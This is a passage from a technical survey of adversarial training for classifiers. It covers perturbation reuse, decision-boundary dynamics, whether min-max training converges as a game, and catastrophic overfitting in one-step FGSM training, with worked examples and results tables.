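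| Random crops and flips | Perturbations realigned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Yes | No | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.71% | 50.96% |

Without realignment, clean accuracy was high and robust accuracy was low, which is consistent with the misplaced perturbations having made weak samples. Dropping the crops kept the perturbations in place, but both accuracies were lower than with realignment.

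ATTA also periodically discards its stored perturbations. Weights change fastest early in training, so perturbations from that period soon stop being useful, and a one-step attack may take many epochs to correct them. Zheng and colleagues restarted from small random noise every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 but never restarted on MNIST.

The one-step version of ATTA took 134 minutes on CIFAR-10, about a fifteenth of the time for PGD-10, and its robust accuracy was about four points higher. Reuse explains only part of the speedup. A ten-step version, which takes as many attack steps per epoch as PGD-10, needed 690 minutes, about a third of PGD-10's time. Other differences must explain this threefold speedup, probably including ATTA's short schedule of 40 epochs.

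*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar shortcut in a method for analysing a language model's weights. During training, the method carries one set of perturbations from batch to batch and takes three attack steps on each batch. For evaluation, it starts with new perturbations and takes more steps, because the old ones might be stuck at a poor local maximum, which would understate the attack's strength.

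Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found similar persistence in text. They perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the language model BERT, instead of swapping words. For the same film review, the perturbations from two successive epochs had the same sign in 77 to 97 percent of dimensions, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

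Yang and colleagues therefore tried making new perturbations only every second or third epoch and reusing the old ones in between. Because their attack takes one step, this cut training time to an estimated three-quarters or two-thirds of the original, respectively. Clean accuracy barely changed, but the effect on robustness depended on the data. The table gives accuracy under BERT-Attack, which replaces words with substitutes generated by a language model.

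| New perturbations | Film reviews (IMDB) | News topics (AGNEWS) | Question–sentence pairs (QNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every epoch | 55.1% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Every 2 epochs | 50.0% | 48.5% | 33.9% |
| Every 3 epochs | 43.1% | 47.8% | 32.5% |

Reusing perturbations for three epochs lowered the score on film reviews by 12 points, although the perturbations' directions change little from one epoch to the next. It barely lowered the scores on the other two datasets.

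The findings on staleness and persistence cover different time spans. Zheng and colleagues tested samples up to three epochs old, while the weak samples in Gupta and colleagues' test were up to about 150 epochs old. Samples therefore usually remain effective for a few epochs but not for a whole training run. They remain effective longer when the learning rate is low, because the model they were made against changes more slowly.

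### How fast the boundary moves

Samples go stale because the decision boundary moves. Adversarial training should move it away from the training points, especially from vulnerable ones, whose margin is smaller than ε. To check whether it does, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, defined the speed of the boundary relative to a correctly classified point x as the time derivative of its margin:

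s(x, t) = dR(x, t)/dt.

R(x, t) is the margin at time t, and time here means progress through training, treated as continuous. A positive speed means that the boundary is moving away from the point. Measuring the speed directly would require finding the margin before and after a tiny update. Xu and colleagues derived a formula that needs only the current nearest boundary point, x̂:

s(x, t) = [ ∇_θ φ(x̂, θ) · θ′(t) ] / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂, θ)‖_q.

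Here φ is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class, so φ is zero on the boundary. θ′(t) is the direction and rate at which training changes the weights. For an ℓ∞ margin, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

The numerator is the rate at which φ rises at x̂ as the weights change. If it is positive, x̂ ends up on the correct side and the boundary moves farther out. The denominator is how steeply φ falls with distance from x. The same rise moves the boundary farther where φ is flatter, because φ then needs more distance to fall back to zero.

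The two-feature classifier with weights (1, −0.2) shows how one update can widen one margin and narrow another. Suppose a batch contains the earlier point (0.5, 0.3) and a second point (0.1, −0.6), both labelled +1. With ε = 0.5, the attack turns them into (0, 0.8) and (−0.4, −0.1). The average of the two updates moves the weights in the direction (−0.12, 0.19), which gives these speeds per unit of learning rate:

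| Point | Margin | Nearest boundary point | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.37 | (0.13, 0.67) | +0.09 |
| (0.1, −0.6) | 0.18 | (−0.08, −0.42) | −0.06 |

The boundary moves towards the second point, which was already the more vulnerable of the two, even though the update includes a sample made from that point. The first point's sample causes this shift because it has more influence on the second weight.

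Xu and colleagues found the same conflict in deep networks. They applied a single update of PGD-10 training, on one batch of CIFAR-10 images, to each of two partly trained models. The first had received ordinary training and had no robustness, and the second had reached 42 percent robust accuracy through adversarial training. Among correctly classified points with margins below 8/255, 28.8 percent had shrinking margins in the first model and 29.4 percent in the second. A single update on one batch cannot show whether the same points' margins kept shrinking or whether later updates restored them.

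When the boundary moves back towards a point, an older sample can fool the model again. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network trained on two-dimensional points. After epoch 116, the boundary had adjusted to that epoch's samples, and the model made more errors on those from epoch 115. To counter this forgetting, the method stores the samples from the last few epochs and adds a TRADES-style penalty for each, with more weight on those the model still gets wrong. The next section discusses whether such forgetting can make training cycle instead of converging.

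### Giving priority to small margins

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict with a method called DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), which trains on the margins themselves. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a later comparison of defences, lists it among the prominent margin-maximising methods, alongside TRADES and MMA. DyART adds a cost to the ordinary loss on clean images:

h(R) = (1/α) · e^(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

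The cost falls as the margin R grows, and it falls fastest when R is small, so the method favors widening small margins. A larger α strengthens this preference, and the threshold r₀ stops the method from trying to widen margins that are already large.

In the two-feature example, no small update can widen both margins, because the two nearest boundary points lie in opposite directions from the origin. Any weight change that raises the score at one lowers it at the other. With α = 3 and both points below the threshold, the slope of the cost gives the smaller margin a weight of 0.58 and the larger one 0.33. That is just enough for the margin cost to widen the smaller margin while narrowing the larger.

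Finding the exact nearest boundary point is slow when there are many classes, because the search must check the boundary with each one. DyART instead uses a smooth approximation that combines all the other classes. This approximate boundary is never farther from the point than the true one, so DyART never overestimates the margin. DyART begins with ten epochs of ordinary training, because its margins exist only for points that the model classifies correctly.

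Among points with margins below 4/255 on the model with ordinary training, DyART cut the share whose margins were shrinking from 29.2 to 15.3 percent. The effect on final accuracy was smaller. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, DyART reached 54.7 percent, versus 53.2 percent for PGD training and 54.3 percent for TRADES. Its clean accuracy was 85.6 percent, almost the same as PGD training and about 2.6 points above TRADES. At larger values of ε, TRADES was slightly more robust. The modest gain suggests either that many of the shrinking margins recover in later updates or that they account for few of the final errors.

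The preference for small margins was also mild in these CIFAR-10 runs. Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and the threshold r₀ to 16/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a point with a margin just under r₀ still gets 83 percent of the weight of a point on the boundary. Some of DyART's advantage may therefore come from training on margins or ignoring distant points, rather than from giving the most vulnerable points more weight.

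### Margins over a whole run

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the margins of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each epoch. In ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even in late epochs when accuracy was barely changing. It fell about as much for training images as for test images.

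When PGD samples replaced half of each batch, the average margin stayed much higher than with ordinary training and declined only slightly. On MNIST, it instead rose slightly and, measured by ℓ2 (straight-line) distance, was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. The attack was limited by ℓ∞ distance, so the benefit extended to a distance measure the attack had not used.

Limited network capacity is unlikely to explain the shrinking margins in ordinary training, since the same architectures kept wider margins under adversarial training. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, because the margins were already shrinking while test error was still falling.

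Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, a difference that averages over all images do not show. The boundary moved towards the misclassified images during both ordinary and adversarial training. It must pass over an image to correct the error, and just afterwards the image is correctly classified but has a very small margin. New vulnerable points can therefore keep appearing even while the average margin holds steady.

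Mickisch and colleagues measured these margins with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards it until the prediction changes. The margins are upper estimates, because part of the boundary may be closer than the point where DeepFool crosses it. If DeepFool overestimates more for adversarially trained networks, the advantage of adversarial training would look too large. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) makes this less likely, since it also finds that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary. It further finds that adversarial training makes the boundary less curved, which should make DeepFool's flat approximation more accurate.

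## Does training against a moving target converge?

Adversarial training resembles a game in which the attacker chooses a perturbation for every input, the classifier chooses its weights, and each responds to the other's last move. Under the min-max objective the game is zero-sum, because the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the classifier tries to lower. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's move is a best response, meaning it does best against the other's current move, so neither side gains by changing alone. If the two sides keep giving best responses and eventually stop changing, they have reached an equilibrium. But an equilibrium may not exist, and even if one does, alternating best responses may not reach it.

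### A cycle in a linear classifier

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating play can fail to converge even when the classifier is linear and both sides respond perfectly. In their game, the label y is +1 or −1, and feature i has mean yμᵢ, so its average has opposite signs in the two classes. The features are independent of one another given the label. The classifier minimises the soft-margin objective

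E[ max(0, 1 − y w·x) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first term is zero when an input's score is on the correct side and at least 1 in size, and it grows linearly as the score falls short of that. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε. The attacker can then push its mean to or past zero, so the feature points to the wrong class. Balcan and colleagues proved that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and the reverse holds for a negative weight.

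Suppose ε is 0.3, a robust feature has mean 1 and a weak feature has mean 0.1. For simplicity, suppose every input lies at its class mean and λ is 1. The best weights against each attack then equal the positive class's means under that attack. Ordinary training first gives the weak feature a small positive weight.

| Round | Sign of weak weight before the attack | Attacked means (robust, weak) | New weights |
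|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | (0.7, −0.2) | (0.7, −0.2) |
| 2 | negative | (0.7, +0.4) | (0.7, +0.4) |
| 3 | positive | (0.7, −0.2) | (0.7, −0.2) |

The attacker moves the weak mean to −0.2, so the classifier reverses the weight. The attacker then moves the mean to +0.4, and the classifier reverses the weight again. Round 3 repeats round 1, so training cycles forever and does not converge.

With one weak feature, the cycle does little damage. A fresh attack lowers the score of a positive input to 0.41, which is still classified correctly. But each further weak feature of this kind lowers the score by another 0.08, relative to the 0.49 that the robust feature contributes. With seven or more weak features, a fresh attack makes every newly retrained classifier misclassify every input.

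The game does have an equilibrium. The attacker lowers the weak feature's mean by only 0.1, to exactly zero, so the feature carries no information and the best weights are (0.7, 0). The attacker cannot improve on this, because a feature with zero weight has no effect on the score. Balcan and colleagues proved that every game of this type has an equilibrium, and that all its equilibria give the same classifier, with zero weight on every non-robust feature. Alternating play does not settle at this equilibrium because, once the weight is zero, all shifts are equally good and the attacker has no reason to choose exactly 0.1. If the attacker leaves the feature alone, its mean returns to 0.1 and the classifier starts using it again.

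The sign-reversal theorem alone does not rule out convergence, since the weights could shrink towards zero. Balcan and colleagues exclude this for data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features with bounded variance. Each weak feature must satisfy ε > 2μ, so that after the attack it points the wrong way more strongly than it originally pointed the right way. The penalty λ must also be large enough, and as the number of weak features grows, the simplified condition approaches λ > σ²/(2(1 − p)²), where σ² is an upper limit on the variances. With p = 0.7 and σ = 1, λ must exceed about 5.6. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the two-feature cycle shows.

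Balcan and colleagues ran a test on synthetic data with 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01, a robust feature that matched the label 70 percent of the time, and an ε of 0.02. Adversarial training reached 100 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss directly gave 70 percent on both.

### Why small steps behave differently

Direct minimisation is possible here because the worst attack on a linear classifier always lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁. Substituting this into the objective removes the attacker altogether:

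E[ max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

In the example, each unit of positive weight on the weak feature adds 0.1 to the score but subtracts 0.3, so the best weight is zero. A negative weight is even worse. Alternating play does not account for this reduction because the classifier refits completely while the attack stays fixed, so a weight of −0.2 looks useful until the attacker responds to it.

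Standard adversarial training also holds the attack fixed, but only for one small weight update. By Danskin's theorem, that update follows the gradient of the worst-case loss if the attack has found the unique maximum, so it approximates minimising that loss directly. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weak weight in the example falls gradually from 0.4 until it crosses zero. The attack then reverses, and the next update pushes the weight back by about 0.004. The weight keeps changing sign but stays within 0.004 of zero.

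Balcan and colleagues' experiment with a linear classifier for handwritten zeros and ones supports this account. When the classifier took one gradient step per attack, adversarial training and direct minimisation gave similar robust accuracy. With two steps, the robust accuracy of adversarial training fell by about 10 points, and with three it fell by almost 20. With five steps, adversarial training had about 20 percent robust accuracy by round 10, compared with about 80 percent for direct minimisation.

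The theorem therefore has little bearing on ordinary PGD training, which takes a single training step against each new attack. The theorem's setup is closer to repeated rounds of offline adversarial augmentation, where developers fully retrain a model before attacking it again, and to rounds of human-written samples.

Keeping the old samples can prevent the cycle. If the classifier in the two-feature example trains on all attacks so far instead of only the latest, the average weak mean is −0.2 after one round, +0.1 after two and 0 after three. Later swings away from zero get smaller, because each new attack makes up a smaller share of the pool. Game theorists use the term "fictitious play" for this kind of response to the whole history. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, thought it would take too much computation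 on image datasets.

Some games do not converge even when both players take small steps. Suppose one player changes θ to lower the loss θδ, and the other changes δ to raise it. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) grows by 1 percent per step. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium instead, as *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) notes for games of this form. That paper also proves a result for matrix games, where each player assigns probabilities to a finite set of moves. When players alternate, their average strategies over T rounds approach equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1/T. *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (2026) cites an earlier result that alternating play converges with negative momentum, which partly undoes the previous step.

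PGD training differs from these games because the attacker takes many steps for each weight update, so it comes close to a full response. "Free" adversarial training is more like them because it updates the weights and the perturbation together. In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) damp such oscillations with a feedback term and prove that training then settles if it starts near an equilibrium. Their experiments cover image generators, not robust classifiers.

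### When an equilibrium exists

Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium depends on an attacker who perturbs inputs even when this gains nothing. Pinot and colleagues studied an attacker who incurs a small penalty, either for each input perturbed or for the distance it is moved. They proved that the game has no equilibrium when such an attacker faces a deterministic classifier.

The proof is based on how the attacker and classifier respond to each other near the decision boundary. An attacker penalized for perturbing inputs moves only those that can cross the boundary. This clears positive examples from a band on the positive side, leaving the few negative examples that naturally lie there as the majority. The classifier's best response is to relabel the band as negative, which moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer optimal. Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist. For example,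 if the two classes are distributed as overlapping bell curves, an attacker who pushes every point towards the boundary leaves the best boundary where it was.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense". Their theorem rules out an equilibrium, in which neither the classifier nor the attacker can do better by changing its strategy alone, but it doesn't rule out a low worst-case error. The min-max objective is to find the best weights when the attacker moves last, and such weights can exist without an equilibrium.

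Randomising can restore the equilibrium. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with inputs on a line. Half of the inputs are labelled negative and lie at 0. The rest are labelled positive and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" only below −0.5, and the other only above +0.5. Under attack, either classifier alone gets every input wrong. Choosing between them at random lowers the error to 75 percent, because moving a negative input to −1 or +1 fools only one of the two. If the attacker also chooses at random which way to move the negative inputs, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The example works only if no other classifiers are available, since one that always answered "negative" would have an error of 50 percent.

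Meunier and colleagues proved that when the classifier and the attacker may both randomise, moving first is no disadvantage: the lowest error the classifier can guarantee equals the highest error the attacker can force without seeing the classifier. Approximate equilibria therefore exist for bounded losses that meet a mild continuity condition. An exact equilibrium requires further conditions, such as a finite set of classifiers to choose from.

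These results show that an equilibrium exists, but finding it is much harder. Meunier and colleagues say that even computing the best attack exactly is usually NP-hard. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes recent algorithms for finding equilibria in continuous games as impractical or infeasible for the adversarial example game.

Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against an attacker penalized for perturbing inputs. They built a mixture from an adversarially trained network and a second network trained on samples that fool it. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 55 percent, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone. Meunier and colleagues trained their mixtures jointly and gained little more than one point, while two networks took about four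 times as long to train as one. They tested with stronger attacks, including several restarts and two losses, so some of Pinot and colleagues' 13-point lead may come from a weaker test.

A robust classifier also does not have to stay random once it is in use. For classifiers that randomise by adding noise to the input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to draw the noise in advance and take a fixed majority vote while keeping the original performance.

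### Guarantees for wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training reaches a low loss for some very wide networks. They treat each attack as setting a new loss function for the classifier. If the network is wide enough and its weights stay near their random starting values, its output is almost linear in the weights, so each of these losses is nearly convex. By a standard result from online learning, gradient descent on any sequence of convex losses has an average loss only slightly above that of the best fixed weights. If some fixed weights near the start withstand every attack, the average loss must therefore be low, and so must the loss in at least one round.

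The guarantee is therefore only that some checkpoint during training has a low loss against the attack used in training. The weights may not settle, and the last checkpoint may not be good. Gao and colleagues also project the weights back after each step to keep them near their starting values. Practical training does not include this projection.

The required width is also very large, growing with the sixteenth power of the number of layers and the inverse seventh power of the permitted error. Ignoring constants, ten layers and an error of 0.1 give a width of about 10²³. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues drop the projection and prove that robust weights exist near the initial weights, but their proof requires a width exponential in the input dimension.

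Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced the required width to a polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks, again without the projection. They assumed that the training points are far enough apart relative to the perturbation budget, and found this to be true for nearly all of a random sample of CIFAR-10 images. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights, in very small steps. The result concerns loss on the training examples, so it does not show that robustness carries over to new inputs.

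Both proofs take the attack as given. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) studied the attack itself and proved that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum of the loss in a polynomial number of steps. Their proof assumes a two-layer network with random weights and a small perturbation budget, so it describes only the beginning of training.

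### When the two sides need different objectives

Even a game that converges may not produce a robust classifier if its loss is a poor measure of errors. Gradient methods can't directly optimize the error count that determines robust accuracy, so the usual min-max objective uses cross-entropy loss instead for both the classifier and the attacker. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the classifier but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the classifier limits the error by minimizing it, but the attacker may not cause any errors by maximizing it.

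Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the true class a probability of 11 percent, one other class 9 percent and the remaining eight 10 percent each. The classifier is still correct, but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. The second gives the true class 49 percent and a wrong class 51 percent, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation, even though it causes no error. This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss rises exactly when probability shifts from the true class to the only other class.

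Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise a different objective instead, the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, which is positive when the classifier makes an error. Their attack, BETA, searches for the best perturbation towards each wrong class separately and keeps the most successful one. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting samples, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is not zero-sum.

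The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and each was tested against five attacks. Measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness, so the table gives each network's lowest result across the five attacks. The best checkpoint is the one that performed best on held-out validation data.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
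|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, the methods differ by only two points, so changing the attacker's objective did little to improve peak robustness. Later in training, the other methods lost two to four points, while BETA lost almost nothing. Robey and colleagues attribute the usual decline to the mismatched objective, but their comparison does not isolate that cause, because on CIFAR-10 BETA runs nine searches per input and PGD runs only one.

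BETA is a simpler way to test trained models than AutoAttack. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's robustness estimate, even though AutoAttack combines four attacks and uses more steps and restarts.

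## Why can robustness collapse within one epoch?

In online augmentation, an attack computes its samples from the gradients of the same model that will train on them. A weight update can therefore lower the training loss either by making the model resist strong samples or by changing the loss surface so that the attack returns weak ones. One-step attacks such as FGSM are prone to the second outcome because they rely on a single gradient.

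For example, suppose a network's score includes the term u − 8u³, where u is a feature that the attacker can change by up to 0.5. A positive input has u = 0 and gets a score of 0.30 from its other features. At u = 0, the score rises with u, so the attacker lowers u.

| Sample | u | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | +0.30 |
| FGSM, one full step | −0.5 | +0.80 |
| Many small steps from the original | −0.20 | +0.16 |
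| True worst case | +0.5 | −0.20 |

FGSM overshoots a shallow dip at u = −0.20 and makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, while an attack that takes small steps stops in the dip. Both miss the sample that fools the classifier, because it lies in the opposite direction from the one the gradient gives at the original input. This gradient masking makes the classifier look robust to FGSM.

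### Label leaking

The FGSM step in this example also reveals the label. The attack lowers u for a positive input and raises it for a negative one, and the cubic term turns either change into evidence for the right class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and called it label leaking. The paper's FGSM-trained network correctly classified 76.6 percent of unaltered images, but 88.7 percent of FGSM images with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

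By their definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies a sample made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding sample made without it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that does not need the true label, because it pushes each image towards the class the model considers least likely. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose changes are presumably harder to predict.

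Removing the leak did not make the network robust. The network trained on least-likely-class samples scored about 74 percent against the attack it had trained on, but 3.0 percent against an iterative version with the same budget, compared with 1.8 percent for an undefended network.

### Taking samples from other models

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined that adversarially trained network and found that its training had weakened the one-step attack. On an ordinary network, the attack reached 19 percent of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with only 7 percent on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's but pointed in less useful directions.

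Two further tests support this explanation. Samples made against the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other, undefended networks, so the trained network had not just learned to recognise strong samples. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6 to 64.8 percent. In the example above, a random step of half the budget lands at u = +0.25 half the time, and from there the gradient leads to the true worst case.

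Tramèr and colleagues describe the outcome as a degenerate minimum of the training objective, where the loss is low on one-step samples but high on the worst permitted samples. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the samples from other, frozen networks, so the model's weights cannot affect the strength of those samples. The method mixes offline and online adversarial augmentation. The table gives error rates for one ImageNet architecture.

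| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on the model itself | Strongest attack transferred from unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Adding a third frozen network barely improved resistance to transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the model, and only a little from more varied samples. The method also reduced gradient masking, but the networks remained vulnerable to iterative attacks computed on their own weights.

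### Catastrophic overfitting

During FGSM training, a model may gain real robustness for many epochs and then lose nearly all of it within one or two, while it still resists FGSM attacks. *Fast is better than free* named this catastrophic overfitting. The paper's CIFAR-10 results, with ε = 8/255, show that small choices in the attack can make a large difference.

| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50, 10 restarts) |
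|---|---|---|
| No random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The paper attributed the collapse to a lack of diversity. Without a random start, FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the model might learn to resist only those corners of the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested this by moving every finished PGD-10 sample to a corner. Training on these samples gave 50.6 percent robust accuracy, compared with 50.5 percent for ordinary PGD-10, so corner samples are enough if the attack finds the right corners.

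"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the average perturbation is about as long as that of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with the shorter step reached 45.4 percent robust accuracy with early stopping, compared with 45.6 percent for the random start. Over a shorter distance, the loss is closer to linear, as FGSM assumes. Random-start training still collapsed to 0 percent at ε = 10/255, so the protection is limited.

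*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) adds that random starts help a model recover from brief collapses. In its test, running a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse began also kept training going without the random start. The problem also occurs with methods other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found it with a one-step version of DeepFool, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it at larger budgets with "free" training and PGD-2.

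### The loss stops being locally linear

To measure whether FGSM's assumption holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ],

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient has the same direction everywhere in the budget, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated. In the cubic example, the gradient keeps its original sign over only 41 percent of the permitted range.

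In an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. At the same time, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1 to 0.0 percent and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5 percent, so FGSM had been an adequate attack until then.

Robustness can collapse even in a small network. In a network with one layer and four filters, one filter became an edge detector that amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters that caused the collapse.

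GradAlign, a remedy for this collapse, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It worked even at ε = 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Robustness still declined slightly in longer runs, which suggests that robust overfitting, a slower decline late in training, is a separate problem.

### Weight drift that the training loss misses

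Gradient alignment describes how the loss surface changes, but not why training fails to reverse the change. Pan (2026) addressed this in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* by saving checkpoints of a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44 to 11 percent while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. The cosine between the training attack direction and the PGD-10 direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

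Pan also saved a running average of the weights, updated after each batch by

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w.

Weight averaging of this kind smooths out short-lived movements. The average kept 44 to 46 percent PGD-10 accuracy throughout the collapse.

For the interpolation test, Pan drew a straight line from the averaged weights to the current weights,

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄),

and measured models along it, computing a new training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its usual level on all twelve lines tested. On the six lines that ended after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69 to 77 percent of its starting value, with most of the drop beyond α = 0.6.

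This explains why training does not repair the damage. Gradient descent moves the weights along a direction v in proportion to the slope of the training loss in that direction. If the loss is almost flat along v, training barely moves the weights back. The PGD results show that the worst-case loss does rise along this line, so a stronger training attack would create the slope needed to move them back.

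The loss may have changed more than "almost flat" suggests. Pan trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the true class to roughly 60 percent instead of 100. With ten classes, the loss is then about 1.4 for a perfect fit and 2.3 for an even guess. If the measured loss included the smoothing, a 7.5 percent change could cover about a sixth of that range.

The collapse was also more gradual than epoch-by-epoch results suggested. In runs with more frequent checkpoints, the two attack directions diverged over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Images for which the correct class had only a small lead in the logits tended to become vulnerable first, and the order was similar in a second, independently trained network.

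### Why the average survives, and when resetting to it works

The averaged weights resist collapse partly because they lag behind the current weights. After 100 updates, the new weights make up only about 5 percent of the average. If lag were the only reason, the average would also collapse within several epochs, but in 7 of 11 published CIFAR-10 runs where the current weights collapsed, it never did. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights.

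Pan argues that the drift is random, so movements in different directions cancel in the average. In the informal proof, however, Pan treats the drift as fluctuating around a fixed point when calculating the average, but as a random walk when calculating the current weights. The average of a random walk does not settle over time, so the proof does not show that averages are safe in general.

The remedy is to replace the current weights with the average when validation PGD-10 accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, and at the start of each observed collapse it was at least 9.6. The average itself deteriorates if the reset comes late. One run recovered with the 8-point threshold and finished at 50.61 percent under AutoAttack, but with a 10-point threshold it reset one epoch later and finished at 7.94 percent.

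Pan applied the resets to a stronger one-step method that penalises differences between the logits for the original and altered images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with ε = 8/255. LIET is a leading fast method. The figures for the other methods come from the FastAT Benchmark.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
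| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

The evidence for the resets is weaker than these averages suggest. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with resets enabled, but only one of those four actually reset. No resets occurred in the reported CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, so the gains there come from the underlying method. A control that reset one run at a fixed epoch, without any detector, did rescue it, with 49.99 percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

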